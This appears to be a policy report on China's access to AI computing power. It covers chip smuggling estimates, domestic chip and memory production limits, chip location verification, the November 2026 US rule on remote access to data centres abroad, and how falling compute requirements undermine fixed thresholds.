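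Chinese officials also publish a count, which was 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. An exaflop here is a billion billion operations a second. The total equals about 1.3 million H100s if the count refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or about 2.6 million if it refers to 16-bit. Both are below IFP's figure of 3.6 million for chips inside China, but the official count may leave out smuggled chips and small sites.

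None of these totals measures how much compute a developer could combine for one training run. ChinaTalk's November model also gives a smaller total that includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, since frontier training needs large clusters. Remote access makes up a third of this smaller total, because the data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad tend to be much larger than clusters of Chinese-made chips. The total stock is a better guide to how many users China can serve than to how large a model it can train.

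### How many chips are smuggled

Researchers have to estimate smuggling from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, comparable to the American developer xAI's total.

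Epoch combined two separate estimates. For the first, it added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and got about 700,000.

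The largest source of uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of it, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It bases this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. The larger concerns the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, although the indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China. The other is the disputed case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. If either allegation were badly wrong, the list's total computing power would fall sharply. The estimate from the Chinese market would change less, because it relies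 on different evidence.

Other estimates overlap with Epoch's. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. In April, ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Epoch and ChinaTalk disagree more about which chips were smuggled than about how many. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

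In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but its size is consistent with the other evidence.

Enforcement has had some results. A case against a company called Hao Global ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere, so total smuggling may have fallen by less.

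Prosecutors usually find out about smuggled chips after they have been shipped. Epoch points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. But detection does not bring the chips back, and selling them within China is legal. The chips also stay useful for years. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H100's generation.

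Smuggling on this scale means the controls do not deny China advanced chips. They may still delay China, because smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price and arrive in uncertain numbers. For comparison, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considered a scenario in which the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, more than four times Epoch's middle estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025.

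### Can China make its own?

If Chinese factories could replace the American chips, export controls would lose most of their effect, however well officials enforced them. Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. ServerNews reports an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia ships. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the figure at 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, using assumptions it calls aggressive, meaning generous to Huawei.

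The Hudson Institute, another American think tank, cites an earlier IFP forecast that Huawei's output would equal 1% to 2% of US production in 2026. IFP, the Council and Hudson all argue for tight controls, so they have a reason to prefer low estimates. But Epoch's similar result makes the general picture more credible.

Chinese production may still have grown faster than these forecasts allowed. IFP earlier forecast that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or at most about 400,000 H100s. Its October estimate for all Chinese designers was 986,000 H100-equivalents. Companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head must account for some of the difference, but Huawei is the largest Chinese designer by market share, so IFP probably raised its estimate for Huawei too.

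Huawei can matter a great deal to China even if it is tiny beside Nvidia. On IFP's figures, Chinese-made chips were China's largest single source of compute by the end of 2026, and a year's production added almost as much compute as all the smuggling to date. Heffernan reports that Huawei had about 28% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, against 34% for Nvidia. Market share exaggerates Huawei's progress, though, because it rises whenever Nvidia sells less in China, even if Huawei makes no more chips.

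Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's. Heffernan cites comparisons in which Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, a design from 2022. According to Hudson, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting thousands of chips into one system, which uses up more of its limited supply.

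SMIC, a state-backed Chinese foundry, makes Huawei's processors. It lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it depends on an older generation of manufacturing technology known as 7-nanometre. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only about 23% of the advanced chips SMIC makes in 2026 work, compared with more than 90% at TSMC.

Despite SMIC's low yields, memory may be the bigger obstacle to Huawei's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's advanced factories could process 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast, Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000 of these. The Hindustan Times is less optimistic, describing SMIC's capacity as limited and its expansion as slow. But even with SemiAnalysis's numbers, Huawei cannot turn all those wafers into useful AI chips without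 enough memory.

### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips, joined by thousands of vertical connections, that sits beside the processor. With slower memory, the processor's arithmetic units are left idle, waiting for data. Epoch AI considers the shortage of this memory the main obstacle to higher Chinese chip production, ServerNews reports. Only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest rely on stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower substitutes.

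China's best hope of replacing foreign supplies is CXMT, its leading memory maker. CXMT has started to produce HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. The Hindustan Times reports that manufacturing problems leave only a fifth of the output usable.

Stacking makes high yields hard to reach, because one fault can ruin the whole stack. If a stack has eight layers and each layer, with its connections, works with probability *p*, the whole stack works with probability *p*^8. When *p* is 82%, only about one stack in five is good, which happens to match CXMT's reported yield. If *p* rose to 95%, about two in three would be good. This is only a rough model, because real factories test layers before stacking them and can repair some faults, but it shows how a moderate improvement in each step could more than triple the same factory's output.

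The memory bottleneck could end fairly quickly if CXMT solved its manufacturing problems and had enough equipment to expand. It would also end if the United States relaxed the ban or smugglers brought in more foreign memory. Huawei could reduce its need for fast memory by designing chips around slower memory, but those chips would perform worse.

SMIC's low yields and older technology would then matter more. Heffernan cites reports from July 2026 that a Chinese lithography machine had entered production, with about five due that year and 20 in 2027. These are deep ultraviolet machines, the older kind that SMIC already uses, so they would help it make more chips but would not let it catch up with TSMC.

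Forecasts for Chinese chipmakers vary with whether they measure output or market share. IFP expects Chinese production to rise to 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about a third more than in 2026. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Both could be right if imports fall, because China could then rely almost entirely on its own chips and still have fewer than it wants.

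Critics of the controls argue that they created this industry by giving Chinese companies no choice but to buy from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations replies that Huawei's small output is evidence that the controls work. Both are partly right, because the controls gave Huawei customers but the restrictions on memory and manufacturing equipment limited what it could sell them. The Council estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. IFP's production figures are newer and higher but total only 2.3 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2027, which supports the earlier date.

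### Chips that report their location

To catch smuggling sooner, officials could require chips to show where they are. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this method to check that a chip bought by a company there was still nearby. A chip in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point, would need at least about 13 milliseconds to reply.

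The test can prove that a chip is close to the server but not that it is far away, because a poor network connection also delays the reply. A chip that stays offline doesn't reply. An inspector would then have to visit the site, but the checks would show which sites to visit.

Regular location checks would improve on current methods. Nvidia once looked in Megaspeed's data centres for the chips the company had imported, and found about 86,000 of at least 136,000, according to press figures that Epoch cites. This does not show that the missing chips went to China, but regular checks would establish whether they had.

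According to the Hindustan Times, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips. The scheme is voluntary, so Nvidia could change or withdraw it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law.

Many other proposals are before Congress. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, wrote that the House Foreign Affairs Committee would discuss a package of bills on chips and related technology on 22 April 2026. They called the package a small subset of dozens of related measures. The Hindustan Times, in its report on Nvidia's announcement, wrote that a handful of bills to cut off China's access to advanced chips were still moving through Congress.

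Location checks would work best against large diversions of new chips, which account for most of the smuggling in Epoch's list. They would do little about older chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install tracking software. They would have no effect on remote access, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents remotely is where its exporter said it would be.

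## Can a state control computing power rented in another country?

The United States can make it risky for a foreign data centre to rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, because most data centres will want more American chips later. It has less power over a data centre that already has all the chips it needs. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has used this dependence on future supplies to control what happens to chips after delivery.

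### Why renting escaped earlier controls

Earlier export controls applied to shipments of goods, software and technical information. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay in a country where they are legal. The company uses them over the internet, sending data and instructions and receiving the results, which may include a finished model.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted for years that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or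 technology to the user". The advice concerned cloud computing in general, and BIS gave it before anyone was training large language models.

The rules treated buying and renting chips inconsistently. Since 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever it is located. BIS confirmed this in guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). So a subsidiary in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, could not freely buy an H100 but could apparently rent thousands of them from a neighbouring company.

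In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to discourage such rentals (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). It warned exporters to be suspicious of cloud providers that trained models for Chinese companies, because the models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not limit ordinary commercial training. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). The act would extend export control law to remote use, but it has not become law.

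Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. The National Law Review attributes much of this demand to data centres serving Chinese customers, although smugglers probably took some of the chips.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect at once because it is an interim final rule, but the public can comment until 18 January 2027.

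Under its main provision, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the combined TPP of all the chips involved). These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

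The limit applies to the computing power these companies can use, not to the size of the data centre, so a very large data centre can serve a small Chinese customer without a licence. Separate sites count as one if they are "linked". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains this as sharing resources, balancing workloads or replicating data as a unified whole. A connection over the internet is enough to link them.

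Licence requirements also cover indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a data centre that rents chips to a customer from an unrestricted country, and the customer then trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An exporter with reason to know about this arrangement needs a licence, just as it would if the Chinese company had rented the chips itself.

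The exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control those customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. US export rules already define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable.

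The duties continue after delivery. An exporter that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about the limit. If the data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above that limit, the operator needs a licence for the change. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says this can apply to chips already installed. Data centres that were serving such companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

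BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule on chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It now says this wording has always covered data centres of any size where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves, although many had reasonably understood the rule to allow rentals.

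The following hypothetical cases show how these tests work together. Each foreign site is outside the countries that have additional licence requirements.

| Data centre | Would new chips for it need a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s, of which a Chinese company rents 500 | No | About 7.9 million TPP, and a small share of the site |
| 20,000 H100s, of which a Chinese company rents 1,000 | Yes | About 15.8 million TPP |
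| Two linked sites of 10,000 H100s, where a Chinese company rents 500 at each | Yes | About 15.8 million TPP in total |
| 600 H100s, of which a Chinese company rents 400 | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | Only 6.3 million TPP, but two-thirds of the site |
| A site in Virginia where a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s | No | Nobody has exported the chips |

### Five countries and two exceptions

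Another part of the rule concerns smuggling more than renting. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman.

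Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. The reports identify the companies involved, any additional end users, the product and the quantity, so BIS can track where American companies are putting their chips. The exemption does not cover the limit on remote access. An American cloud company could fill a data centre in Johor without a licence, but it would still need one to rent 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese developer.

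The rules differ for the United Arab Emirates. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval, and certain recipients need no licence.

The main exception to the data-centre control covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content. A data centre can provide more than 12 million TPP for these systems without a licence if BIS receives a report naming the customer and the amount of compute. The exception excludes systems that generate new text, images, video or software, so a Chinese company can use it to rent chips to choose which videos to show its users, but not to run a chatbot.

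The rule also makes it harder for foundries to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing some shipments to Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Baidu.

### What a developer could train below the limit

BIS did not convert 12 million TPP into a number of chips or a size of training run, but both can be calculated. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Twelve million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s.

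Chips in a real training run do useful work for only part of the time. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second

A rented cluster just below the limit would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. It would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese developer therefore cannot train a frontier model on such a cluster quickly enough to be useful.

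The developer could still train a capable model. DeepSeek disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as H100s, and 758 H100s would supply that many in about five months. The developer could also improve an existing model, which usually takes much less compute than training one from scratch.

Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if they are newer. The National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s, or four of its largest server racks, would exceed it. But TPP does not measure memory, so a company that wants to run models can do more within the limit by renting H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s but more memory.

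The limit also seems to apply separately to each unlinked data centre. A developer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and use all 7,000 for inference or separate experiments. Combining them for one training run would presumably link the sites and put them over the limit. But each provider would see only its own part of the work, so it might not know it needed a licence.

Chinese companies have sought deals far above the limit. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but cancelled the deal in early November after US officials raised concerns. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, the lease would have been more than 130 times the limit.

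### Why a foreign data centre might comply

The United States claims authority over advanced chips even after they have been exported, resold and installed. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this claim to regulate foreign operators. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even if the chips have not moved or changed owners. An operator is liable even if another company imported its chips.

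Regulating a service this way is legally uncertain. WilmerHale writes that BIS appears to be expanding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that it is unclear whether the law permits every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The 90-day deadline is especially unclear, because the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift for existing data centres.

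The United States has a stronger legal basis for restricting new shipments than for regulating the rental of installed chips, since export controls have long depended partly on how a buyer will use the goods. If a court decided that BIS could not regulate such rentals, BIS could probably still refuse licences for new chips. The rule relies on the threat of refusal, because data centres that ignore the deadline face "future export restrictions".

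The threat works best on an operator that will need new chips. One that plans to replace its chips in two years, or to build another site, could lose much more than the income from one Chinese customer. An operator with a finished building and a single Chinese tenant has less to lose, because it could keep renting out the chips it has, possibly for years.

BIS can put more pressure on an operator by adding it to the Entity List, which could cut it off from other US goods and deter lenders and customers. The law firm Katten advises owners and lenders, as well as operators, to check how the rule affects their existing customers.

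An operator could escape this pressure if it had another source of good chips. Huawei is the obvious candidate, but it makes too few chips even for the Chinese market. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export rules, so switching suppliers might expose an operator to the same penalties. If Huawei's production grew enough to supply foreign data centres, the United States would have less influence over operators willing to take that risk.

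BIS has also threatened the governments that host these data centres. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, published in The Next Web (Stan, 2026), lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. A host government can send inspectors into a data centre or cut off its electricity, which the United States cannot do.

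### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia chose to cooperate, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported two days after BIS released the rule. CNA put investment in Malaysian data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. The trade minister had also announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

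On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, on the Entity List with six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry then had data centre operators told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. The instruction goes beyond what BIS could enforce alone, but it does not ban Chinese customers in general.

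Singapore is also cooperating, and both Singaporean and US authorities are investigating Megaspeed. Singapore has an additional reason to help because it is one of the five countries where exporters now need licences, and BIS considers a country's cooperation on enforcement when it reviews applications.

The United States and China, the two sides of the dispute, both matter to Malaysia's economy. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the national total. Across all industries, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China. Malaysia risks losing Chinese customers if it enforces the American rule and losing access to the chips if it ignores the rule.

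Investors have already become more cautious. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects might struggle to find funding if they relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia might never materialise. That is one person's guess, and some of this capacity might not have materialised anyway, because operators sometimes reserve more electricity than they expect to use.

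Malaysia's cooperation matters because so much of the rented compute is in Johor. ChinaTalk reports that three sites there hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Officials could check most of the known capacity by visiting a few buildings. But Epoch's data covers only sites that researchers have found, and smaller providers may be harder to identify.

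### What the rule leaves open

BIS says it will review licence applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, and it expects about 100 more applications a year, but it has not said what factors it will consider. It could approve most of them, which would change little, or refuse nearly all of them. ByteDance and Alibaba had earlier applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without a decision. This suggests that BIS is cautious about very large requests, but it is weaker evidence of how BIS would treat an ordinary data centre that wants to keep one Chinese tenant.

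Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to existing providers whose data centres apply for a licence but do not receive one within 90 days. Cautious operators may drop Chinese customers before the deadline, while others may keep serving them and hope that BIS approves their applications.

Chinese companies might also rent chips in the United States. The rule does not cover data centres there because its legal basis depends on chips being exported or transferred within a foreign country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to close this gap, but BIS might need another legal basis to do so. The Remote Access Security Act could provide one if Congress passed it. For now, the United States limits rentals abroad more tightly than rentals at home, where it has the most direct authority over data centres.

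The exception for recommender systems could become another gap. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a major short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance. Much of that computing might qualify for the exception, but chips used to recommend videos can also train language models. A data centre operator may not be able to tell which of these its customer is doing, and a report to BIS does not prove that the customer is using the chips as it promised.

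Intermediaries make enforcement even harder. A Chinese company could rent through a business that hides its real owner, or ask a foreign partner to train a model on its behalf. The rule prohibits these arrangements when the exporter or operator knows about them, and because it requires information about customers, deliberately avoiding that knowledge is riskier. But a customer who lies convincingly might still deceive both the chip supplier and the data centre. In ChinaTalk's model of the rule, the largest unknown is the share of rented compute that the rule will stop.

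The rule may still change before these questions are answered. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, describes no amendments since the rule was published. BIS could revise the rule after the comment period ends in January, a month before existing providers must have their licences.

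## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The US limit on rented clusters stays at 12 million TPP until officials change it, but developers keep learning to train better models on the same hardware. If training efficiency improves at the published rates of 3- to 60-fold a year, a training run using a tenth of the compute could match today's frontier models in about two years or less. This trend is the strongest technical reason to expect control of computing power to become obsolete.

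### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP of training today, and *g* is again the factor by which that requirement falls each year. After *t* years it takes:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

The time until the capability fits under a fixed threshold T follows the earlier formula for delay, with C0 / T in place of the shortage *R*:

t = ln(C0 / T) / ln g

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The table shows how soon a capability that needs that much compute would fit under two lower limits, 10^25 FLOP (the EU AI Act's threshold) and 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP (roughly what a rented cluster just below the US limit can perform in 90 days).

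| Yearly fall (*g*) | Requirement halves every | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 16 | 3 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 11 months |

To keep catching the same capability, regulators would have to divide the threshold by *g* every year. A threshold of 10^26 would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years if *g* is 3, and to 2.4 × 10^22 if *g* is 16. Each cut would cover more developers, most of them building ordinary products, and eventually the clusters would be too small for officials to find. Methods for spreading one training run across many small sites would make detection even harder.

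### Where the estimates come from

The earliest measurements used image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. It seems to have fallen faster for language models.

The estimate of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted standard collections of text. They began with a known formula for a model's prediction error, L:

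L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each weight and each piece of data count for more in later years, and estimated how fast their value must have grown to fit the results. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, which later writers round to 3.

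The formula assumes that all developers at a given date are equally skilled, which they are not. Ho has since called an objection to this assumption potentially devastating, because correcting it might make the estimated rate much lower or higher.

For the estimate of 6, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They assumed that a model's score equals *k* ln F + *b*, where F is its training compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. To find *k*, the benefit of compute alone, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Their average for *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by:

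e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The result depends on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations give rates of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they put the full range at 1 to 50.

The figures of 16 and 60 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. Scher took scores from an index that averages ten tests. At each score level, he listed the models that had set a new record for the least training compute, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the record fell. The median fall between 2023 and 2025 was 16-fold a year. An average using weights he chose himself gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

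The higher figure depends heavily on one score level, where the record for least compute fell at a rate of about 30,000 times a year over less than seven months. xAI had reached that level first with Grok 3, using a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, a drop too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. Without that level, Scher's own weights give a rate of about 25. The median is less sensitive to individual models. When a reader objected that wasteful models were driving the results, Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest version of Llama 3.1, and the median stayed at 16 while the average fell to 44. He forecast a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

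### Why they differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The estimate of 3 covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's figures also include gains from post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and to reason. He also counts models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, while the estimate of 6 excludes such models.

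Scher was also measuring how quickly others catch up, which can be faster than progress at the frontier. The first developer to reach a capability often uses more compute than necessary because it doesn't yet know what works. Later developers know that the capability is possible, and may know how the first one reached it. The speed of catching up is the better measure for a government worried about the spread of a known danger. A secret project with no access to other developers' models or methods would probably progress more slowly.

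*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Erdil and Besiroglu, shows that the measured rate for image classifiers can also vary about tenfold depending on how hard the target capability is. As compute grows, even old methods soon reach an easy target, so better algorithms appear to contribute little.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviewed the published estimates, including his own, and found that their error ranges together ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Across that range, a tenfold fall would take between seven months and a little over three years. This guess seems a better basis for policy than either 3 or 60 because it includes post-training and allows for wide uncertainty.

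Ho himself finds it hard to explain a tenfold annual gain by algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. That would not help regulators, because a developer with good data still needs less compute.

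### Do small developers gain as much as large ones?

The formula uses the same *g* for training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the gains are much smaller for small runs. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Their experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and improvements described by other researchers added less than another tenfold. The combined gain was under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implied for 2012 to 2023.

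Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that work better at larger scale. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training runs of 2023. On their figures, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data together explain 88% of the gain they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

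If this is right, catastrophically dangerous models on a single consumer GPU are further away than a constant *g* suggests. This is less helpful to a regulator with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a run of that size is large enough to benefit from most of the improvements.

The evidence also has a serious gap, because the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP while the conclusions concern runs about 100,000 times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown, and infers that capabilities would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI's review is more cautious, noting that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

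Past progress may also be a poor guide to what developers would do under a lasting compute shortage. Most of it came from companies whose compute was growing quickly, which gave them good reason to look for methods that worked well at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a long-term compute limit might lead researchers to develop better methods for small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Export controls put Chinese developers in a similar position.

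### Cheaper chips

Cheaper chips let more developers pay for a given amount of computing, but they do not help a model fit under a compute threshold, because the threshold counts operations. If each year the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* and a dollar buys *h* times as much computing, the cost of training to that capability falls by a factor of *g* × *h*.

Chips improve more slowly than algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* uses about 1.3 for *h*, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a six-decade average of about 1.5. The cost of running models shows a similar pattern. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that better hardware lowers the price of reaching a given test score by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and better algorithms by a factor of about 3 for open-weight models.

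If *g* is 3 and *h* is 1.3, the cost of training falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. It then takes 1.7 years to fall tenfold, compared with 2.1 years for the compute alone. If *g* is 60, cheaper chips bring the tenfold fall in cost forward by less than two weeks.

One early case fits the lower rates. Pilz and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price. That implies the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year from chips and algorithms together.

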